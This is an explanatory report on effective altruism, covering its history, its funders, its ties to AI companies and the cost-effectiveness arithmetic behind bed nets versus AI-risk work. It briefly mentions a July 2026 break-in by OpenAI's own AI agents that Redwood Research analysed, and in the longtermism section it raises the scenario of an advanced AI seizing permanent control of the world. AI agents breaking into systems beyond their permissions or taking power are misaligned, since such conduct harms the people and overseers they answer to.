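# Effective altruism, its funders and the politics of AI regulation

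## The movement and its main funders

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide where money and time do the most good. It is loosely defined and has no central authority. Its followers focus on global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risks such as advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who defends the movement, called catastrophic risk "the most controversial one" in an AFP explainer carried by The Standard.

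Effective altruism attracts a fairly narrow group of people. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey by the movement's online forum in which 70% of respondents leaned left, about 69% were men and the average age was 32. Many followers have taken jobs at the leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because they think advanced AI could do enormous good but also destroy humanity. That belief and donors' money brought the charity movement into the politics of AI regulation.

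### From a 1972 essay to a movement

The argument behind EA is much older than the name. In November 1971, when at least nine million refugees from East Bengal were destitute, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. His principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A weaker version, which is enough for his purpose, requires us to prevent only what is very bad, and only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with the child's death.

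Most readers will agree that they should save the child in the pond. Singer argues that the principle they have accepted applies regardless of distance or how many other people could help, so a neighbour's child ten yards away and a stranger in Bengal have the same claim on us. He considers the reply that if everyone gave £5 there would be enough for the refugees, so nobody owes more than £5. He answers that not everyone will give, so anyone who gives more than £5 prevents more suffering. Singer concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty, although ordinary morality treats it as generosity. The natural objection is that this asks far too much of people. He accepts that it asks a great deal, but denies that our reluctance is evidence against the argument.

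Singer granted in the essay that we may be better placed to judge what a person nearby needs, which would be a reason to help neighbours first. But he thought that expert observers and relief organisations had by then mostly removed this difficulty.

GiveWell grew out of a spare-time project by eight friends in the finance industry, who were trying in the mid-2000s to work out where to donate. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, useful information about what charities did, and whether it worked, was rarely public, and the private foundations they asked refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and turned the project into a full-time charity evaluator. GiveWell tried to establish how much good a charity did, whereas existing ratings looked at things like overhead and executive pay.

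The other founding strand came from Oxford. Toby Ord, a philosopher influenced by Singer, decided in 2009 to give away a large part of his income. With his wife, Bernadette Young, and a fellow philosopher, William MacAskill, he started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. It launched in November 2009 and, by its own count, had 64 members within a year, who had pledged $21 million. Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income* now lists 11,207 pledgers. In 2011 the Centre for Effective Altruism became the umbrella charity for both Giving What We Can and a new careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, according to the EA Forum.

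None of this had much to do with AI. The movement's interest in AI owes much to a neighbouring movement, rationalism, whose followers first gathered online around the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has argued for about two decades that an AI far more intelligent than people could kill everyone. Rationalists and effective altruists share many members and ideas, according to the AFP explainer in The Standard. Within EA, MacAskill and other philosophers turned to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that distance in time makes no moral difference, much as Singer had argued about distance in space.

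### Choosing a cause

Singer's principle requires people to give but doesn't specify what to give to. GiveWell compares charities, but a donor willing to fund anything must first compare problems, such as malaria, prisons and pandemics. Effective altruists usually judge problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest EA-linked grantmaker, so its version of this test, set out in *Strategic Cause Selection*, matters most in practice.

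Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention and money it gets from others, on the reasoning that the first dollars spent on a problem achieve more than later ones. Tractability is the chance that more philanthropic money would produce real progress. All three are stand-ins for cost-effectiveness, which nobody can measure directly across such different problems.

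Coefficient Giving illustrates the test with lead poisoning. On importance, it attributes more than 1.5 million deaths a year to lead. On neglectedness, philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on the problem, about a hundredth of what they spent on diseases with a similar toll, such as malaria and tuberculosis. On tractability, it points to Bangladesh, where a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric, the authorities acted, and a later study found blood lead levels roughly 30% lower. These inputs are rough, and in its renaming announcement Coefficient Giving (2025) puts the deaths at around one million. That discrepancy hardly affects the ranking when funding differs a hundredfold, and the test is meant to find differences large enough to be clear even with bad data.

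Coefficient Giving now gives importance considerably more weight than it did a decade ago, and tractability somewhat less, because it found that it could not predict well which problems would remain intractable. A field that looks hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five. These changes favor speculative causes. A threat to everyone alive scores about as high on importance as anything can, and in 2015 hardly anyone was funding work on AI risk, so the main objection to it under the test was doubt about its tractability.

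Once a funder has picked its causes, the test also leads to different kinds of work in each. A funder can track a programme to reduce lead exposure by measuring lead in people's blood, but nobody can observe a fall in the probability of a catastrophe from bioterrorism. For that kind of work, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants "less illuminating" and relies instead on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another.

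### Who pays

GiveWell funds programmes that save or improve the lives of people in poor countries, such as mosquito nets, malaria drugs and vaccination. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Its method requires a lot of staff, with 79 people on the research team alone.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the foundation's grants. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent in June 2017. Coefficient Giving (2025) writes in *The Story Behind Our New Name* that for most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". It has since begun to seek other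 donors. They supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* by its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026). Coefficient Giving funds both welfare and the reduction of catastrophic risk.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the most important individual donor on the existential-risk side, which is concerned with human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023) lists him as a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, his own account, reports $51 million in grants for 2024. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which appoints outside "recommenders" to read applications and propose amounts. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based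 on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives a figure of $34.92 million for the 2025 round, which had twelve recommenders.

SFF's process is far quicker and more personal than GiveWell's. One recommender, the blogger thezvi (2025), says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he didn't have time to seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on rules of thumb. He gave priority to groups that help ensure "AI does not kill everyone". For 2026, SFF added small separate rounds for animal welfare, climate change and human enhancement, also funded by Tallinn.

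The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, does advocacy and grantmaking on existential risk. Elon Musk funded its first grants to academic researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm. Its *Finances* page credits the institute's long-term stability to an unconditional gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and says that the institute takes no donations from Big Tech. The profile *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* on InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks advocacy groups, values the gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. This endowment makes the institute much less dependent on other EA-linked donors than most groups in the field.

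Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge mostly direct other people's donations. Longview advises wealthy donors, mainly on catastrophic risks from AI and other technologies, and received early operating support from Coefficient Giving. Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to pledge part of what they earn from selling their companies to charity. It recommends welfare and catastrophic-risk charities, and InfluenceWatch lists it as a funder of the Future of Life Institute.

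The biggest pool of money supports both global health and work on AI risk, while GiveWell specialises in the first and Tallinn in the second. Through Coefficient Giving and its staff, Tuna and Moskovitz have paid for malaria drugs, vitamin A supplements, campaigns for caged hens and research on AI risk. The largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health, according to a Forbes India profile of the couple. Coefficient Giving is also a major backer of GiveWell, Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient Giving's. So when global health and AI risk compete for money, much of the competition happens inside a single budget, and the people who settle it accept the case for both. Coefficient Giving handles the disagreement by dividing its money among several moral outlooks, a practice it calls worldview diversification.

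### What "EA-linked" can mean

Politicians, journalists and the organisations themselves use the EA label for very different degrees of connection to the movement. An organisation may have taken EA money, as a grant or an investment. Its staff or leaders may belong to the movement or be close to people who do. It may describe itself as part of EA, or it may only act on ideas common in the movement, such as the idea that AI could end humanity.

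Organisations often have some of these ties to effective altruism but not others. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that OpenAI called in to analyse a break-in by its own AI agents in July 2026, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). That is a strong financial tie, whether or not Redwood's staff call themselves effective altruists. Coefficient Giving itself keeps the movement's ideas but distances itself from the name. Berger told Smith that the EA label "definitely has a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement. He also said that EA's goal of using reason and evidence to help others is "pretty core" to the work, and that Coefficient Giving pays for much of EA's infrastructure. Tuna prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label".

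Financial ties are the easiest to check because grants and investments have dates and amounts, though a grant does not prove control. Self-description is the easiest to change, and people have had good reason to change it since Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire and one of EA's most vocal supporters, was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud in 2024. Shared ideas are the weakest evidence of a tie, since many people who worry about AI have never met an effective altruist.

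### Anthropic as a test case

Whether Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts as tied to effective altruism depends on the kind of tie meant. Dario Amodei runs the company, which he co-founded with his sister Daniela and others.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Bankman-Fried was also an early investor. Forbes India put Moskovitz and Tuna's stake at about $500 million in November 2025. They had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, Tuna says, to put any large return into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be a main channel for their donations once the company goes public. Berger responded that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

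The ties are also personal. Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, was once Dario Amodei's roommate and is now married to Daniela Amodei. Curi and Caputo (2026) write in *Scoop* that her husband "once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety". That philanthropy, Open Philanthropy, also had large programmes in global health and farm animal welfare. Leaving them out is a common mistake, and it makes the whole movement look like an AI lobby.

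Anthropic's leaders do not describe themselves as effective altruists. Curi and Caputo quote a 2025 *Wired* story in which Daniela Amodei said of EA, "I don't identify with that terminology". In the same story Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles Claude is meant to follow, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also told interviewers that he is not a member. These denials may well be sincere, and they cannot be checked because the movement is loosely defined and has no membership register. But they concern only identity and do not change the facts of the investments and the family connection.

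The influence of EA's ideas on Anthropic is harder to establish. Forbes India says that EA principles partly shaped the founding of both Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei argued for slowing AI development because of its risks, which is close to what many EA-linked groups want. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk also called for a slowdown, so calling Anthropic EA-linked on the basis of that view would not distinguish it from most of its rivals.

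A memo that circulated in the White House the same month goes further and places Dario Amodei at the foundation of the movement. The founding accounts don't support this. GiveWell names Karnofsky and Hassenfeld as its founders, and Giving What We Can names Ord, Young and MacAskill. Anthropic has links to effective altruism through its early investors and its founders' personal ties, but its leaders reject the label.

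## Two ways of deciding where a dollar does the most good

The welfare and existential-risk wings of effective altruism use much the same method. Each estimates how much good an amount of money would do, allows for the chance that it does nothing, and compares the result with other uses of the money. They disagree about whose lives to count and how much evidence an estimate needs before anyone should act on it.

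### From malaria trials to a cost per death

Bed nets are a good example of the welfare method because GiveWell has reported on them since 2009 and publishes almost every step of its calculation. The nets block mosquitoes and contain insecticide that kills or repels them. GiveWell pays for them mainly through the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that buys nets for mass campaigns run by national malaria programmes.

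GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) begins with a review of 23 randomised trials from 1985 to 2002. Five of them compared treated nets with no nets and counted malaria cases, which fell by 45% in the groups that received nets. Only about 70% of people in those groups slept under one, so GiveWell estimates that cases fell by 64% among those who did. It then lowers this figure to account for mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide, weaknesses in the trials and differences between the trials and today's campaigns. The reduction that remains is 51% for Uganda. GiveWell assumes that deaths fall by the same proportion as cases.

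A net delivered in Uganda costs $4.25. GiveWell estimates that families use 63% of the nets, that 1.8 people sleep under each one and that 17% of those people are under five. Protecting one young child therefore costs about $22, and $1 million protects about 45,000 of them. Each net gives roughly two years of full protection before it wears out, so $1 million buys about 89,000 child-years of protection.

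Without nets, malaria and the illnesses it contributes to would kill about 0.64% of these children each year. Cutting that rate by 51% over 89,000 child-years prevents 294 deaths, at about $3,400 each. GiveWell's final figure for Uganda is higher, about $5,000, mainly because it reduces the estimated benefit by 32% to account for the possibility that other funders might have paid for some of the nets anyway. Across the places where GiveWell funds nets, preventing a death costs from about $3,000 to $8,000.

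To compare nets with other programmes, GiveWell converts every benefit into a common unit, the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Averting the death of a child under five counts as 116 units, a moral judgement that no trial could confirm. On this scale, the Ugandan nets do 15.5 times as much good as giving the same money to poor people in cash. Nearly a third of the benefit comes from the higher incomes that children may earn later in life if they avoid malaria. The evidence for this comes from two studies of historical eradication campaigns. GiveWell discounts those studies by 70% and is still "nervous" about how much its estimate depends on them.

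The range of $3,000 to $8,000 covers differences between places but leaves out most of the uncertainty about any one place. Few deaths in malarial regions have a reliable recorded cause. GiveWell guesses that for every death directly due to malaria, the disease is a hidden contributor to another 0.75. Its staff consider Ugandan death rates from 0.3% to 0.9% plausible, and that range alone moves the result from 8 to 21 times the value of giving cash.

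In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where malaria kills an unusually large share of young children. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death averted. The grant will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional, because the Global Fund, the main international funder of malaria programmes, would otherwise have bought nets with money that it will now spend on delivering them. GiveWell also worries that such a large grant could lead other funders to cut their own spending on malaria. GiveWell's central range for the grant's cost-effectiveness is 5.4 to 20.8 times its benchmark, so the low end is below its funding minimum of 6 times.

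The trials are more than twenty years old, so GiveWell also looked for the effect in recent data. Its *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* uses a household survey from 2023–24 to compare families who lived near each other on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. The analysis found that the net campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths. This evidence is useful but weaker than a trial, because provinces differ in other ways too. GiveWell hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and was still reviewing the results in August 2026. In *Against Malaria Foundation* (2025), on an earlier round of net grants, GiveWell also acknowledged "significant ITN research debt", meaning unanswered questions about insecticide-treated nets that could change its estimates.

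A cost of $5,000 per death averted is therefore a best guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But people can measure most of its inputs, and GiveWell can check afterwards whether it was roughly right.

### The argument from future lives

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, began from the number of people who could ever live. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposes that ten billion people could live around each of the ten trillion or so stars in our local supercluster of galaxies. If so, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. His estimate is far higher if minds can run on computers.

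Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though his argument so far seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should therefore make reducing existential risk the first priority.

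Ten years later Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, showed that the argument does not depend on space travel. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) lives of normal length could still be lived. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

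Bostrom explicitly assumes that a life usually has positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. This last assumption matters most, because someone who rejects it can accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still reject his conclusion. To defend it, he quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second prevents all later generations from existing.

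Bostrom advises people to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this "maxipok" and offers it as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral goals as well. Some people who share his concern for the far future think the rule is too narrow. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research group Forethought, argues that many other ways of improving the far future rival extinction prevention in expected value.

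Hilary Greaves, also an Oxford philosopher, and MacAskill of Giving What We Can gave the fullest statement of the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They defend the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which they define as everything from roughly a century ahead. Their benchmark for the best that money can do in the near term is bed nets. At their figure of $4,000 per life saved, $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. They then need to find at least one option that does far more good in the long run.

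One difficulty is that the effects of most actions fade. A grant made today may have no predictable influence on anyone in the year 3000. Greaves and MacAskill agree that this is often true, but point to states of the world that last once they begin. Extinction is one, because humanity would be very unlikely to evolve again. Permanent control of the world by an advanced AI would be another, whether the AI seized power itself or a dictator used it to entrench his rule. If money can change the probability of entering such a state, its effect does not fade.

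How much that change is worth depends on how many lives lie ahead. Greaves and MacAskill work with three estimates:

- Their main estimate is 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion), which gives some weight to space settlement and to conscious digital minds.
- Their low estimate is 10¹⁸.
- Their restricted estimate is 10¹⁴ (100 trillion), which is ten billion people per century for a million years, with no chance at all of space settlement or digital minds.

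They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how effective work on AI risk is. In a survey of 352 AI researchers that they cite, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI was 5%. To be cautious, they assume a 0.1% chance over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would cut that risk by a hundredth. If these guesses are right, the spending would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. On the restricted estimate, every $100 then saves 100 lives on average, which is 4,000 times the figure for nets.

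They run the same calculation for other dangers, where leaving out space and digital minds matters a great deal. With those left out, another $100 spent on detecting large asteroids would save 0.00003 lives, far fewer than nets. Spending it on stronger health systems against pandemics would save 0.02, slightly fewer than nets. AI is the only one of the three that still beats nets, and it also has the least evidence behind its numbers.

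### One billion dollars, with and without future generations

Suppose a donor must choose between spending $1 billion on nets, at GiveWell's figure for Uganda of $5,000 per death averted, and spending it on the AI work that Greaves and MacAskill describe. For simplicity, assume the cost per death averted does not rise at this scale. The table shows what the money achieves on average, depending on whose lives the donor counts.

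| Use of $1 billion | Whose lives count | Expected lives saved | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | People alive today | 200,000 | 1 |
| Cutting extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁹ | 50 trillion times as many |
| The same cut | 10¹⁴ future lives | 1 billion | 5,000 times as many |
| The same cut | 8 billion people alive today | 80,000 | 0.4 times as many |

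If future generations count, the number of future lives determines the result. Even on the restricted estimate, someone who thinks Greaves and MacAskill are a thousand times too optimistic about what $1 billion can do would still prefer AI work to nets. GiveWell's estimate of the cost per life is uncertain, but halving or doubling it would not change the ranking either.

If only people alive today count, the size of the future no longer matters, and the nets save more lives when the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. The comparison depends on that probability and on how far money can reduce it. At the surveyed researchers' 5%, with the same one-in-a-hundred success rate, the AI work would save four million people, twenty times as many as the nets. So a donor with no interest in future generations can still put AI first, but only if they believe that the danger is fairly high and that money can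 reduce it.

According to a comment in the EA Forum discussion *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities do if it cost less than $234 billion. That break-even point fits a cost of around $3,000 per life; at $5,000, it would be about $400 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious guess implies a cost of $1 trillion for the same reduction, which is why the nets come out ahead in the table.

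Counting years of life instead of lives would further strengthen the case for the nets, because most of the deaths they prevent are of small children, who have most of their lives ahead of them. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom assumes that sudden extinction would take about 40 years from the average living person. On that assumption, he puts extinction "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease for someone who cares only about existing people, and says such a person has no easy answer about where to direct their efforts.

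He allows one exception. If some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the far future, perhaps because science finds a way to halt ageing, they also stand to gain vastly. People who die of old age before the breakthrough would miss out just as people who die in a catastrophe would, so this version of the argument gives a strong reason to develop technology quickly, which has to be weighed against safety. Two people who both fear extinction can therefore disagree about slowing technology down if one cares about humanity's future and the other about people now alive.

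### Tiny probabilities and unknown effects

In the example, giving $100 to the AI work lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. It seems strange to let a child die of malaria for such a small chance, however large the benefit. Yet if we always choose the option with the highest expected value, we must give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large benefit. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Bostrom's 2013 figures come close to it. He argues that if there is even a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion people.

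Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on how we treat very small probabilities. Longtermists can partly reply by pointing to the restricted estimate, in which AI work still does more good even though space settlement and digital minds are given no weight. An individual's one in a trillion is also a share of a larger combined effect, since each billion dollars that funders spend together changes the probability by one in 100,000.

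This reply seems right for a future of 10¹⁴ lives. It is much less convincing for the main estimate, where nearly all the value comes from scenarios that few people think likely. Greaves and MacAskill explain that a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, far more than any more ordinary possibility adds. A donor who is risk-averse, or who distrusts probabilities that nobody can check, could reasonably set such scenarios aside.

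Another objection is that we know almost nothing about the long-run effects of our actions. Small events change who meets whom and therefore who is born, and these changes multiply over centuries. The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation and we can decide based on the foreseeable ones. This works when we have no reason to expect the unknown effects to go one way rather than the other. It works less well for AI, where there are reasons on both sides. Research meant to make AI safer could also make it more useful, and so speed up the development of dangerous systems. If so, we can't be sure whether the research does more good than harm, and multiplying its effect by 100 trillion lives makes the possible mistake larger.

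Greaves and MacAskill answer that uncertainty is a reason to choose different longtermist projects. A society that doesn't know what would help could pay for research into the question, or save money in a fund until a good opportunity appears. Their argument fails on these grounds only if every such option is hopeless too. That is a fair point about society as a whole, but it doesn't help a funder who must decide this year whether a particular AI grant is likely to help or harm.

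Ignorance of long-run effects is a problem for bed nets too. Bostrom thinks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk than through the lives themselves, but nobody knows whether it would raise or lower that risk. GiveWell leaves such effects out, and Greaves and MacAskill leave out the distant consequences of nets when they use them as a benchmark. Anyone who gives future people full weight faces this problem whichever cause they choose, while someone who counts only people alive today can ignore most of it.

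### Why high risk can weaken the case

David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at the same Oxford institute as Greaves and MacAskill, accepts most of the longtermists' moral assumptions but disputes their arithmetic. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he points out that if humanity escapes a catastrophe this century, it still faces the risks of every century after. Preventing extinction today therefore gains only as much future as humanity would go on to have.

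If the risk is a constant *r* per century, humanity can expect to last (1 − *r*)/*r* full centuries from now. At a risk of 20%, close to the figures that many longtermists give for the present century, that is four centuries. With ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future lives is 40 billion, compared with 100 trillion in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. At a risk of 1%, it is about a trillion.

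In the example above, a one-in-100,000 cut in risk would then be worth about 400,000 lives if the risk is 20% per century. That is only twice the figure for nets, so the uncertainties on either side could reverse the ranking. If the risk is 1%, the same cut would be worth about ten million lives, or fifty times the figure for nets. Thorstad's arithmetic shows that if the risk is high and stays high, reducing it in one century achieves much less than longtermists claim, even though they often argue that their cause is urgent because the risk is high.

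He makes a related complaint that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is larger than it sounds, because it refers to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be no more than about two in a million. People today can affect the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the risk a million years from now.

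The correction can make a large difference to cost estimates in biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from pandemics by 1%. In one of their models, each year of life saved cost $18 to $50, less than Thorstad's rough benchmark of $100 for the best global health programmes. When Thorstad recalculated the cost with a total risk of 20% per century and a reduction that lasts only for the present century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. Even with a total risk of 1%, it was $1,800 to $5,000.

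The standard reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If so, getting through the next century or two would secure most of the future, and the larger estimates of the value of reducing risk would hold again. The hypothesis may be true, but the argument for existential-risk work then needs a reason to believe that the risk will fall that far and stay low, as well as that it is high today.

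Thorstad also questions how many people there will be. Longtermist estimates usually use the number that Earth or the galaxy could support, whereas demographers expect births to fall. In one projection he cites, by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. The one-in-100,000 cut would then be worth at most 300,000 lives, about the same as the nets.

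Projections over many centuries are very uncertain. Fertility could recover if groups that have many more children than others become a larger share of the population, or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad finds neither convincing, because birth rates are falling even in the most fertile groups, and washing machines and fertility treatment haven't reversed the trend so far.

Space settlement could still make the population enormous, but here too the result depends on risk. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity begins to spread through space a thousand years from now, at a tenth of the speed of light. Reducing extinction risk then beats a near-term programme comparable to the best in global health only if the risk per century is below about 1.3%. When Thorstad changed just one assumption, so that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet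 before moving on, the threshold fell to about 0.15%. His population estimates leave out digital minds. A longtermist can still appeal to them, but would then be relying on the kind of speculative scenario that his estimates avoid.

Greaves has since put limits on the argument. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, she and Tarsney say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive one is true. Her earlier paper with MacAskill relies on the fact that very little money went to these problems in 2021, and the two say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on them.

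### What governments should pay without longtermism

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the benefits to a country's present citizens, already justifies spending far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters than governments do now. They think longtermists should use this case with governments instead of their strongest argument, that future lives count fully. That argument would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today for a small reduction in existential risk, and no democratic government could act on it.

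American agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The same one-in-100,000 cut in the risk of extinction would save about 3,400 of 340 million Americans on average. At $10 million each, that is worth $34 billion, so the government should be willing to pay $1 billion for it even if it counts only Americans alive today. A donor who counts everyone alive today, and who could buy nets instead, should pay no more than $400 million. The donor's limit is much lower because nets save lives so cheaply, while governments rarely have to choose between AI policy and nets and already spend millions of dollars to prevent a single death at home.

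This makes the case for action on AI much less dependent on unusual moral views. Someone who rejects longtermism, or has never heard of it, can support public spending on catastrophic risk for the same reason they support fire codes. The case still needs evidence, though. The $34 billion figure depends on Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion would cut the risk by one in 100,000. If the true reduction were forty times smaller, the spending would fail the government's test as well. Shulman and Thornley also count only the benefits of prevention. A rule that slows AI may delay useful technology, and a government would have to subtract the value lost to the delay.

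### Splitting the budget

Private funders can't avoid the choice as a government can, because they can buy nets instead. Averaging over the moral disagreement doesn't help much either, because the view with the biggest numbers determines the result almost regardless of how much the funder doubts it. Suppose a funder thinks there is only a 10% chance that future people should count as fully as Greaves and MacAskill propose. On the restricted estimate, $1 billion of AI work is still worth 100 million lives, against 200,000 for nets.

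Holden Karnofsky proposed a different rule in *Worldview Diversification*, a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of moral values and opinions about evidence that tend to go together. Under one worldview, measured benefits for people alive today might take priority; under another, the suffering of farm animals might count for a lot; under a third, the long-term future might come first. A funder that finds several worldviews plausible gives each a substantial share of the budget, then looks within each share for the grants that do the most good by that worldview's standard. It can then compare nets with vitamin supplements, and one AI project with another, without deciding how many nets an AI project is worth.

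Karnofsky gives several reasons for this. Because returns diminish, spreading money across fields avoids spending too much on the weaker opportunities in any one of them. He also argues from fairness that if supporters of each worldview had to agree on a rule before knowing which of them would control the money, they would probably all want a guaranteed share. Finally, a funder that works in several fields builds up knowledge and staff in each, which makes it easier to change course later.

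Diminishing returns alone don't justify giving money to nets. In the 10% example, AI work does 500 times as much expected good as nets, so its returns would have to fall very far before a dollar did more expected good spent on nets. The case for funding nets depends on fairness and on refusing to base the whole decision on one speculative number. That refusal seems sensible when the number rests on guesses, as the AI estimate does, but it means giving up expected value as the final test, which many effective altruists find hard to accept.

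The most common criticism is that the rule doesn't determine how large the shares should be, so the choice may reflect the interests of the staff or the main donor more than any principle. Fixed shares can also produce inconsistent decisions. They imply a rate of exchange between, say, preventing a child's death and sparing hens from cages, and that rate shifts whenever the opportunities in one field change, even if nobody's values have. At some point both programmes could do better by their own standards if they moved money between them, but separate budgets make such trades easy to miss.

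The boundaries between the shares are uncertain too. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, even people who care only about those alive today should want AI work, so a change of opinion about the facts can move a cause from one budget to another. The division of money among welfare causes is also uncertain because of farm animals. Greaves and MacAskill note that campaigns against factory farming might do more near-term good per dollar than bed nets, but they set these campaigns aside to avoid comparing species. A funder who made that comparison and gave hens even modest weight might find that most of the welfare budget should go to animals.

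Large funders still divide their money. Coefficient Giving (2026), which also funds AI safety, provided $212 million of the $276 million for nets in the DRC and called this its largest grant ever.

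## The first AI grants and the FTX money, 2015 to 2022

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, began funding work on AI risk in 2015, a year before Karnofsky published his case for dividing the budget among worldviews. Its first AI grant was small and went mostly to university researchers. Over the next seven years, EA-linked donors paid for a seat on OpenAI's board, a think tank in Washington, training programmes for researchers and an expensive congressional campaign.

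### The first call for proposals

The first public grant competition in AI safety followed a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The institute also published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, and their agreement persuaded Musk to give the institute $10 million. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants.

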